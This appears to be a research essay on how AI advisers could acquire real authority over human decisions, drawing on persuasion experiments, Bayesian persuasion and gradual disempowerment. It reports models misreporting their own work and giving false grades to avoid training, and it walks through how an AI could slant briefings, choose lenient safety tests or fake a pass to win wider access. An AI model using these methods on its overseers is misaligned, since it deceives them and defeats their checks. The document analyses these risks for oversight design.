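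An AI system seeking a wider role might have a weak case for it, so it matters whether AI can persuade people of false claims as well as true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The difference between the two effects could have been due to chance, even though about nine in ten of the theories were false.

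The standard version of GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, and almost as effectively. When the researchers added a one-line instruction to use only accurate arguments, the model's effect in favour of conspiracies fell sharply, to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at about 11. Some of the drop came from conversations in which the model set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

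The remaining 4.6 points show that true statements can mislead people. Even without the instruction, most of the models' claims in favour of conspiracies were accurate, but the models picked suggestive facts and left out the context. An AI system could argue for its own expansion in the same way, by listing every order that human approval had delayed and leaving out the mistakes that approval had caught.

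Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly followed instructions to argue for a conspiracy theory, and raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists promoting falsehoods, though most of them had not done so.

Corrections worked well in experiments by Costello and colleagues. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second conversation went through its false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the conspiracy then fell by 19 points, to below where it had started. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while those who used it often were harder to persuade. Officials who consult an AI system every day may well also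 trust it more, so we can't tell from this evidence whether they would be easier or harder to persuade than other people.

### What happens in ordinary use

All of these experiments paid people to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant like ChatGPT and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions applied only when the subject came up naturally, for example in a conversation about jobs. Another group used the normal assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about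 basic income.

Eight weeks of stealthy persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or roughly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or roughly 12 points. That is close to what the British experiments found, so the assistant itself was able to persuade people. If the policy had been on a ballot, the stealthy version would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

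One reason for the gap is that many people never received the message. The assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, it had reached a third of its intended audience, and the researchers had to add an economics news story and suggested topics to reach 60 percent by the end. To estimate the effect on people it did reach, they divided the average shift by the increase in the share of people who heard the assigned argument:

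0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is twice the average effect, but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The average effect was therefore smaller by a factor of two because the message didn't reach everyone, and by a further factor of five because the message was weaker. The assistant typically wrote 54 words about basic income when it brought the subject up, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the stealthy messages' effect may also have faded, since many came weeks before the researchers measured it, whereas they measured the open conversation's effect immediately.

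Participants who used the stealthy version were slightly more likely to call the assistant biased and less willing to keep using it. But people rated the open conversation as far more biased, and it still influenced them ten times as much. An AI system may therefore not need to hide that it is arguing for something, as long as people keep listening.

The experiment could overstate or understate how much an AI assistant would persuade people in ordinary life. Few Americans have firm views on basic income, which should make them easier to persuade, and the researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. But the assistant's instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company determined to influence its users could train a model to persuade instead of just giving it instructions.

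### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterm elections in November 2026 were a chance to observe AI persuasion on a large scale. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used chatbots to text voters, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who is "personally pretty against AI". NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the business expected this to be a revolution, while others thought political texts would stay annoying.

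Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for the effects afterwards and found hardly any. In one campaign, only 1.7 percent of the voters contacted replied to the chatbot, and 10 to 20 percent of those kept talking for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied had moved by 13 points, as in the British experiments, the average voter contacted would have moved by only 0.2 points.

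Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of this spending, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli argues that effective AI persuasion should have produced the opposite error. The polling error is weaker evidence than the reply rate, because polls can be wrong for many reasons and AI-generated advertisements are one-way messages, a format in which AI was less persuasive in the experiments.

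Tadepalli and Simon both conclude that the main limit on AI persuasion is the difficulty of getting people's attention. Participants in experiments have agreed to read long messages, whereas canvassers have to keep people from closing the door. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen's group that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. AI has made arguments almost free to produce, but the total cost falls by only a quarter to a half because campaigns still have to pay to reach voters.

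The field experiment supports them, with one refinement. Its participants used the assistant for weeks and paid attention to it, but not to the subject it tried to discuss.

### Superhuman persuasion

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that many people, perhaps including himself, would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences".

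If superhuman persuasion means changing opinions more than the best available humans do, AI has achieved it in short text conversations between strangers. The experiments didn't test speech, meetings or long relationships, where a trusted colleague might be more persuasive than either a debater or an AI.

These results don't come close to showing that AI can talk almost anyone into almost anything. In the 2026 experiments, 48 percent of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to different groups of humans. That is a large difference, but most opponents still didn't come to support the position, even though changing their minds had no consequences for them. In the 2025 results, the effect also grew slowly with model size. A future model might find methods that work far better than listing facts, but none of these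 studies found one.

### An AI that argues for its own deployment

None of these studies tested an AI system that argued for its own deployment, and none used officials as the audience. The nearest real case is the July incident that AISI reported, in which an expert software maintainer refused to approve a model's code despite pressure from the model. One refusal is weak evidence, so any conclusions about officials have to be inferred from experiments on other people.

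Getting attention is the easiest part of persuasion for an AI adviser, because an official who consults it every day already reads what it writes. The field experiment showed that attention alone isn't enough, because the subject also has to come up. But the purchasing manager whose orders go out late raises the subject herself when she asks what to do. The system can then argue openly and at length, and AI persuaded people best under those conditions.

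The state in the earlier deployment example thought there was a 30 percent chance that its rival would deploy, and would deploy its own system if that estimate rose above 40 percent. The conspiracy experiments are the closest match to this example, because participants rated how confident they were that a claim was true. An increase of 13.6 points would raise the state's estimate to about 44 percent, enough to change its decision. The 1-point shift from stealthy persuasion would not. Governments don't form estimates the way individuals in a survey do, but the comparison suggests that an adviser wouldn't need extraordinary persuasive ability to change a close decision.

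Expertise should make officials harder to persuade. In the 2026 experiments, the AI's lead over humans was 5.4 percentage points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is small, but even a well-informed member of the public knows far less than someone who has worked on a subject for 20 years. The protection also depends on what the official is an expert in. A general may know a great deal about drones but very little about how an AI system behaves outside its tests, and would have to rely on someone else for that knowledge.

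Officials also have their own interests at stake, whereas each participant could lose at most a £1 bonus. A manager who expects to lose staff to an AI system will look for flaws in its case. One who has promised savings may want to be convinced, much like the committee in *AI 2027*. Officials may also have to defend the decision to colleagues, which could make them more careful. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for a conspiracy raised people's private belief in it but did much less to make them willing to post in its favour.

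Rival advisers are probably the best protection. In the experiment, corrections more than reversed the effect of misleading conversations, but they came immediately, and participants learned that the AI had deceived them. A real official might hear the other side weeks later, without being told about the deception. But human advisers would be better equipped than the debaters, who had to type every message during the conversation and couldn't paste in prepared text. Advisers could bring documents or their own AI system.

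An official could also limit how much the system writes. The AI lost its lead when it had to write at human length and speed, so a one-page limit on its recommendations might remove much of its advantage over human advisers. The AI would still be persuasive, because the slowed version was as good as a coached champion.

The fading of an AI system's persuasive effect offers limited protection, because people can act before it fades. If an official signs a two-year contract for the system on the day they talk to it, the system will still be in place ten months later, even if the official no longer finds its argument convincing.

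## How an AI system could steer decisions by controlling information

The persuasion experiments measured what happens when a model argues for a position, but an AI adviser may be able to steer a decision without arguing. Officials rarely collect the facts for a decision themselves, and whoever collects them chooses which ones the officials see. A review of persuasion research by the economist Kamenica (2019) lists three ways to change what people do: alter their incentives, make an action easier for them, or give them information. An AI adviser's job is to supply information, so it can use the third way even though it usually can't pay or threaten anyone.

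### From the search to the report

The purchasing manager from the earlier example, whose orders go out late, asks the system for a briefing on whether to let it approve orders under $10,000 by itself. Suppose that over the past year, waiting for her signature delayed 60 of these orders, at a cost of $200 each, and her checks caught 15 mistakes that would have cost the firm $30,000 in total. The delays cost $12,000, so her checks save the firm a net $18,000 a year, and she should keep approving these orders herself. The system could lead her to the opposite conclusion without making a false statement.

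An AI system could start steering a decision by choosing what to search for. A search for late orders would find all 60 delays but none of the mistakes, which staff recorded under "corrections". The system could then truthfully report in its briefing that approval cost the firm $12,000. Even if the manager read every document the search had found, she wouldn't learn what was missing.

Even if the search is complete, the system can still choose what to put in the summary. Suppose one of the 15 mistakes would have cost $23,000 and the other 14 $500 each. A one-page summary could say truthfully that a typical mistake would have cost $500 and leave out the total. The manager could compare the summary with the full file, but she asked for a summary because she had no time to read the file.

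The system might then offer to approve orders under $10,000, to approve orders under $25,000, or to leave things as they are. The first option looks like a compromise between the other two. The system doesn't mention the option of appointing a deputy to sign when the manager is busy, which might prevent most of the delays and keep the checks.

Models may routinely leave out some kinds of option. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis (that there is no effect), though people propose them more freely. This finding may not carry over to business advice, but if it does, an AI adviser would seldom suggest that a change might make no difference.

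The manager might ask for a trial before she decides, and the system could propose which orders to include. If it proposed only repeat orders from familiar suppliers, it would do well, but the trial would leave out unusual orders like the one that may have caused the $23,000 mistake.

Finally, whoever reports the trial's results may give the manager only one of two correct success rates. Suppose the trial covers 200 orders, and the system can't process 20 of them but gets 178 of the other 180 right. Its success rate is 99 percent if the report counts only the orders it processed, and 89 percent if the report counts all of them.

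Models already make mistakes of this kind when they report on their own work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a case in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own set-up had caused them. In another Epoch AI test, agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and that the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

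Small omissions add up over these steps. If each of the five steps left out a fifth of the remaining facts against the change, only about a third of the original ones would reach the manager.

### Formal and real authority

The manager still makes the decision, whatever the briefing leaves out. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions and depends on who knows more.

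In their model, a boss and a subordinate have several possible projects to choose from, some of which would be very bad for one or both of them. With probability E, the boss finds out what every project is worth and picks the one she likes best. With probability e, the subordinate finds this out and proposes his own favourite. If only the subordinate is informed, the boss approves his proposal, because it probably has some value to her and a blind choice could be much worse. The subordinate therefore has real authority over a share of decisions equal to

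(1 − E) × e

Suppose the purchasing manager properly investigates 20 percent of decisions and the AI system is well informed about 90 percent of them. The system then effectively makes 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 percent of the decisions. If her workload grows and she can investigate only 5 percent, the system's share rises to about 86 percent, although her formal powers haven't changed.

She might not notice much difference in the results. Suppose the system's favourite choice is worth 70 percent as much to the firm as the best one. The firm gets about 70 percent of the best possible value overall when she investigates 20 percent of decisions, and about 65 percent when she investigates 5 percent.

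When the manager approves what she hasn't checked, she is making her best choice given what she knows, not being lazy or gullible. Aghion and Tirole compare her to thesis examiners who see only the finished thesis and usually have to accept it. They show that overload and urgency both increase a subordinate's real authority. A warning that a rival country is months ahead could therefore help an AI adviser by giving officials a reason to deploy the system and less time to check what it tells them.

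Any adviser who knows more than the boss has some real authority, so having it is not a sign of bad intentions. It is also limited, because the boss can always overrule the subordinate, and she would stop approving unchecked proposals if she thought his interests were too far from hers. Aghion and Tirole also see a benefit in leaving subordinates alone, since people put less effort into finding good projects if they expect their boss to overrule them. That benefit may be smaller with an AI system, which might work just as hard under close supervision.

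### When the system chooses the test

A decision-maker who reasons perfectly and knows that her adviser is biased can still be influenced. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) proves this with the example of a prosecutor who chooses which investigation to conduct and must report the full result to a judge. The example works with the same numbers if the prosecutor is replaced by an AI system that wants more access.

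A committee will extend the system's access only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the system is safe. At the start it is 30 percent sure, so without further evidence it refuses. If a test always revealed the truth, the committee would approve 30 percent of the time. But the system chooses the test, and its chance of approval is highest with one that always passes a safe system and passes an unsafe one three times in seven.

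Of 100 systems in this position, 30 would be safe and 70 unsafe. All 30 safe systems would pass the test, and so would 30 of the unsafe ones. A system that passes therefore has an even chance of being safe, which is just enough for the committee to approve it. The committee knows how the test works and why the system chose it, but still approves 60 percent of the time, twice as often as it would if it knew which systems were safe.

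A committee that reasons correctly can't be misled on average. Its belief after the test is 50 percent in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four, which averages to the 30 percent it started with. But a failed test leaves the system no worse off, because the committee was going to refuse anyway. The system therefore does best with a test that, when passed, only just convinces the committee.

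The committee gets no benefit from this test. If it had refused all 100 systems without testing any, it would have judged 70 of them correctly. With the test, it is correct on the 40 it refuses and on 30 of the 60 it approves, which is also 70. The committee never refuses a safe system, so anyone who reviewed its refusals would find no mistakes.

One defence is to demand stronger evidence. The system's best possible approval rate is 30 percent divided by the confidence the committee requires. If the committee wants to be 90 percent sure, the rate falls to 33 percent, and the test has to catch 20 out of every 21 unsafe systems. But if the committee is already confident enough to approve, the system has no reason to propose any test, because the result could only lower the chance of approval.

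### Adding an independent test

The committee could also commission its own test. Suppose this test never fails a safe system and catches 80 percent of unsafe ones. All 30 safe systems would pass, along with 14 of the 70 unsafe ones. The committee refuses any system that fails, so it approves at most 44 percent of the time, whatever other test the system proposes. A system that passes the committee's test is about 68 percent likely to be safe, which is already enough for approval, so the system does best if the test it proposes adds no information.

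A weaker independent test might not help. If it caught only half of the unsafe systems, 35 would get through. The system could then propose an easier test of its own that 30 of those 35 would pass, and the committee would again approve 60 percent of the time. Assuming the system can adjust its own test in response, the independent test lowers the approval rate only if it catches more than four in seven unsafe systems, or about 57 percent.

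| Evidence the committee sees | Safe systems approved (of 30) | Unsafe systems approved (of 70) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| The truth | 30 | 0 | 30% |
| The system's chosen test | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| That test, made easier, plus an independent one that catches half of unsafe systems | 30 | 30 | 60% |
| An independent test that catches 80% of unsafe systems | 30 | 14 | 44% |

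### What the example assumes

The example assumes that the committee knows exactly how the test works. If it thought that unsafe systems passed three times in seven when they actually passed six times in seven, it would approve 90 of the 100 systems, including 60 unsafe ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no form of communication can get a committee that understands the test to approve more than 60 percent of the systems.

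The system also has to report the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow cite real rules that require this. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial in advance if they want a leading journal to publish it. Such rules make it harder to hide a bad result, but they don't stop anyone from choosing an easy test. The assumption of honest reporting also may not hold for AI systems, since some of the models Lynch and colleagues studied gave false grades when the truth would have led to training they opposed.

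*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* drops this assumption. In its model, the interested party sometimes controls the body that reports the result, which then announces whatever that party wants. Suppose the committee knows there is a 20 percent chance that the AI system can fake a pass. Of the 70 unsafe systems, 14 would pass by cheating. The system can compensate with a stricter test that passes only 16 of the other 56, so 30 unsafe systems still pass and the approval rate is still 60 percent. This works until the chance of cheating reaches three in seven, or about 43 percent. Above that, a pass can never convince the committee, so the system never gets approval. A system that planned ahead would therefore want the testers to have a fairly good reputation.

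Another assumption is that the system doesn't know whether it is safe when it chooses the test. If it did know, choosing an easy test might reveal that it is unsafe. A further assumption is that "safe" and "unsafe" are the only possibilities. Tadepalli, in *Bayesian persuasion*, applies the model to AI but doubts that anyone could list all the relevant states of the world in most real cases. Neither a real committee nor the system that proposed the test could work out that it passes unsafe systems three times in seven. The exact percentages won't carry over to real decisions, but the reason for having someone else choose the tests doesn't depend on them.

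### Bias towards AI in advice and estimates

Today's models often tilt information in favour of AI, whether or not they do so on purpose. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, for five recommendations on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of company to start. The questions didn't mention AI, but 75 percent of the lists included it, usually in first place. AI was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, and in 41 percent of those about investment. These results don't prove bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear. The researchers also asked for the best or most promising options at the moment, which encourages fashionable answers.

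Salary estimates are easier to judge because official records give the true figures. Trabelsi and colleagues had the models estimate pay for 2,004 American jobs, half in AI and half outside it, matched by occupation, state, industry and other details. The models overestimated pay by 11.0 percent for the AI jobs and 3.5 percent for the others. When the researchers changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI one, the estimates rose by 10.2 percent. The AI jobs actually paid only 2.7 percent more than their matches.

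The bias goes beyond enthusiasm for technology in general. When the models estimated how many degrees and certificates American institutions had awarded, they overestimated the figure for AI programmes by 28 percent more than for similar programmes in other areas of computing. The researchers turned off or minimised the models' reasoning where they could, so a model that reasoned before answering might do better.

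All 11 models, from nine companies, were biased in the same direction on both salaries and degrees. So a manager who checks one model's advice on automation by asking another is likely to get a similar error and may mistake the agreement for confirmation.

### Preference for their own name and work

A general bias towards AI doesn't benefit a purchasing system if the firm buys a competitor's product, but models also tend to favour themselves. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models lists of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked them to put one of two model names next to each word. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 all strongly favoured their own names when tested through their public websites.

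The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which apparently lacked the usual opening instruction telling the model that it is ChatGPT. When they added one line saying so, the preference returned. When the line said instead that the model was Gemini, it preferred Gemini.

The same thing happened when the models gave practical advice. GPT-4o rated the safety of hospital chatbots on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it gave a GPT-based chatbot an average of 4.77 and a Gemini-based one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, the averages were 4.57 and 5.12. Across these ratings and others of job candidates and security software, the models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity about 66 percent of the time, although a Gemini model under its true identity rated a Claude-based chatbot as slightly safer than a Gemini-based one. Telling the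 models to be neutral made almost no difference.

A firm could reduce this bias by removing product names before it asks a model to compare products. That won't help if the model prefers its own work for other reasons, such as style. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Almost half of the effects had largely disappeared. For example, models' preference for research abstracts written by AI had reversed. But models that judge answers now favour their own even more strongly than when researchers first reported this bias.

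Epoch AI found a similar preference in November, when it tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, and that they preferred their own output to better human work. This may simply be because a model judges writing by the same standards it uses to write, and so rates its own output highly. But the bias matters for deployment, because a firm that asked such a model whether staff or the model should write its reports would probably get an answer too favourable to the model.

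### Why bias is not evidence of a plan

These studies don't show that any model was trying to be used more widely. Unlike the payroll test proposed earlier, they didn't vary the consequences of the model's answer, so they can't show whether the model answered to bring about those consequences or would have answered the same way regardless.

Several of the results fit a habit better than an attempt to promote AI. Overestimating the number of degrees in AI doesn't get a model more work. GPT-6 Astra's mistake in its pilot experiment made AI models look worse than they were, not better. A system trying to spread GPT-4o would be unlikely to start favouring Gemini because of one line in its instructions, unless it believed that line. Lehr and colleagues say that their results don't imply sentience, agency or free will.

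A bias towards AI may also have ordinary causes. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that models learn from a lot of text that links AI with growth and innovation, that developers tell them they are AI assistants, and that training on human approval rewards answers that sound ambitious. Later models then train on text written by earlier ones, which could reinforce the bias.

The bias can still lead managers to give AI systems more access than they should, because an inflated estimate misleads them whatever caused it. It would also make a deliberate attempt to gain access harder to detect. A system that wanted a wider role could bias its advice about as much as other models do, and nobody would have reason to single it out. Measuring the bias of ordinary models is therefore useful, because a system that was much more biased than the rest, or biased only when it stood to gain, would then stand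 out.

### Slanted help with writing

People also come across selected information when they use AI to write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions people expressed in their posts and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

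*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People who write alone search their memory for ideas, whereas people who write with AI spend more time judging and developing the ideas it suggests. They can reject any suggestion, but they are less likely to think of a point the assistant never raised. The purchasing manager is in the same position when she chooses from a list of options someone else wrote.

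Jakesch and colleagues surveyed participants soon after the writing task, so the shift in opinions may have faded later, as the effects of persuasive conversations mostly did. But someone using a writing assistant has already chosen the subject, whereas in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot's subject had to come up in conversation first.

AI writing assistance can also mislead readers. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how it changes readers' impressions of writers and their opinions. For example, officials in a ministry might all draft their memos with the same assistant. A minister who read ten memos in favour of an AI project could then mistake them for ten independent judgements, even though some of the enthusiasm came from the assistant.

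### AI as a source of news and the Grok incidents

Chatbots select information for the general public too, though most people still get their news elsewhere. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 countries and territories, 7 percent of people and 15 percent of those under 25 said they used AI chatbots for news each week. These figures are from early 2025 and don't include people who read AI summaries in search results without thinking of this as using a chatbot.

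Chatbots' answers to questions about the news are often unreliable. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 such answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem in 45 percent of them, most often with the sources. These errors don't necessarily favour anyone, but whoever controls a chatbot can also change its answers on purpose, as several incidents with xAI's Grok showed in 2025.

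In February, users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them so that people could check for other such changes. After the "MechaHitler" episode in July, xAI said that a faulty update, live for 16 hours, had made Grok too likely to echo users' extremist posts.

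In another incident that month, which seems to have involved no such change, Grok 4 sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering users who asked for its opinion on controversial subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. According to xAI, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinions, but that because xAI had made it, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. The model's reasoning about its identity affected what it searched for, much as a single line about identity affected the ratings that Lehr and colleagues collected.

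Employees made the changes in the February and May incidents, so the incidents are evidence about people's control over AI. But they also show that editing a piece of text can be enough to tilt the answers that a very large number of people receive. An AI agent with permission to edit other agents' instructions could make the same kind of edit.

People noticed the changes to Grok quickly because it posts many of its replies in public, where thousands of users can compare them. An AI system that briefs a single ministry has far fewer readers who could notice a change.

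## How influence could become lasting authority, and what limits it

An official persuaded by an AI system can still change her mind later, and the persuasion experiments suggest that she often would. For the system's influence to last, something else has to sustain it after the persuasion fades. This can happen if the people who used to make a decision gradually lose the ability to make it.

### How advice becomes a decision nobody else can make

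Suppose the purchasing manager lets the system approve orders under $10,000 and still signs the larger ones herself, on its advice. At first she checks every recommendation and finds two errors in a hundred, so she starts checking only one in 20. This is a sensible use of her time, but she now learns very little about the system. If its error rate tripled to six in a hundred, she would find a mistake only about once every 330 recommendations. Meanwhile, the firm's records would show that she almost always agrees with the system, which looks like a reason to give it more authority.

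*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) cites experiments in which people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm, but finds too little evidence to say how widespread delegation to AI is. A firm can keep people from accepting an AI's recommendations automatically by checking a fixed share of them at random, even when the AI's record looks good, and by occasionally planting a faulty one to see whether anyone notices. Airports similarly test baggage screeners by sometimes adding fake images of weapons to their X-ray displays.

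Next, the firm loses the skill of comparing suppliers, as its buyers move to other jobs or get out of practice and new staff never learn. There is some evidence from medicine that skills can fade quickly. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI aid for colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the aid, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28 percent of patients before it was introduced and 22 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. The obvious remedy is to have staff do part of the work unaided, but this costs money every week and helps only if the firm ever needs to withdraw the system.

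The firm also builds other processes around the system. The accounting software takes orders directly from it, suppliers negotiate with it, and only its memory files record why the firm dropped a certain supplier. The manager may still be in charge on paper. *Machine Organizations* raises this problem about OpenAI, where it estimates that machines do over three quarters of the research labour. If the officer responsible for an activity no longer does the job the title implies, jailing them wouldn't change what the organisation does. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, gives a similar figure of more than three days of research output from agents for each human day. These figures don't measure control, though, and people may still choose what the agents work on. Organisations can limit this kind of dependence by keeping records that people and rival systems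 can use, and by practising a day of work without the AI.

All of this raises the cost of withdrawal. In the earlier example, the manager's checks on small orders saved the firm a net $18,000 a year, which it lost when she gave them up. If she discovers the mistake after a month, going back might cost $2,000 and save $54,000 over the next three years, so she goes back. After two years, going back might cost $70,000: $25,000 to recruit and train a buyer, $30,000 to rebuild the software, and $15,000 in losses from late orders during the change. That is more than the firm would save, so it keeps the system even though the system has not improved.

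If the firm had kept a trained buyer, going back would have cost $45,000 and been worthwhile. It only needs to limit its dependence enough that withdrawing costs less than living with the mistake.

A system that sought to keep its authority would benefit from these changes and might encourage them. But firms struggle to replace old accounting software for similar reasons, even though that software has no goals. The fact that a system is hard to withdraw is therefore no evidence that it sought to be.

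### The retirement of GPT-4o

Users' attachment can also make a model hard to withdraw, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. The model had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed most users' access to it. Thousands of people protested, many under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option for paying users. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six months later, on 13 February 2026.

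Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. About 13 percent described relying on the model for work or other practical tasks, and about 27 percent expressed emotional attachment to it. One user who ran a creative business called losing the model without notice "a huge blow". Lai also found that people who described the change as forced on them were more likely to protest in terms of rights.

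Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28 percent said nothing else could adequately replace it. Only about 2 percent of the posts Wu could interpret were mainly about finding an alternative.

We can't tell from either study how common these feelings were. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. In its January announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But the episode does show that a fairly small group can get a leading AI company to reverse a decision about a model within days.

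Users organised the campaign, and the warmth they said they missed is enough to explain why. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o planned it, but the effect could still matter for safety. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If a developer discovered a serious fault in a popular model, it might face the same protests when it needed to act quickly.

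OpenAI eventually withdrew GPT-4o, after making the change easier to accept. It says that it used the feedback to improve the personality of later models and give users more control over their tone, and that most people had moved to GPT-5.2 before it announced the retirement. It also offers organisations temporary access to some older models if their work depends on them (*Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*). A few users still tried to recreate GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Users' attachment delayed the withdrawal but didn't prevent it, and the delay might have been longer if a government had needed the model to pay pensions.

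### Losing control when no AI seeks power

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies even if no AI system tried to take it. They observe that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well, both because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems have always depended on people. A government that relies on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep them reasonably content, because any of them can refuse to cooperate.

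If AI systems do most of the work, governments and firms no longer need people's cooperation, and people find it harder to deliberately steer them. Workers can't strike effectively when a firm can replace them, and consumers without wages have less to spend. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded mainly by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

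Competition pushes companies and countries to delegate decisions to AI. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country may fear falling behind its rivals for the same reason. Each decision to delegate can be reasonable for whoever makes it. Attempts to fix one problem may worsen another. For instance, if a state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, it would relieve poverty but leave people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

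Elections could continue throughout. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law says. They might also need other AI systems to review the answers. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the politicians would keep formal authority but lose nearly all real authority.

Something similar has happened to the British monarch, who still has to assent to every Act of Parliament. The last one to refuse was Queen Anne, in 1708. This shows that formal authority can last centuries longer than real authority. But Parliament gained its power partly by force, as well as through quiet delegation. It fought a civil war, executed Charles I and drove out James II, so the example only partly supports the idea that rulers lose power without noticing.

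### Objections to gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that competition could weaken most people's influence but doubts that everyone would lose power. Even if wages disappeared, income would still go to the humans who own capital. Dozens of people run the few leading states and AI companies. If they had truthful AI advisers, they would learn that they were about to lose control and could agree to prevent it. The notes conclude that the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge. They estimate that universal disempowerment by well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

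In a discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one of the paper's authors replies that good advisers may not be enough. If several neighbouring states were in an arms race and each had a brilliant AI diplomat, the diplomats might end the race, or they might compete to be the first to make binding threats. The author is unsure which is more likely.

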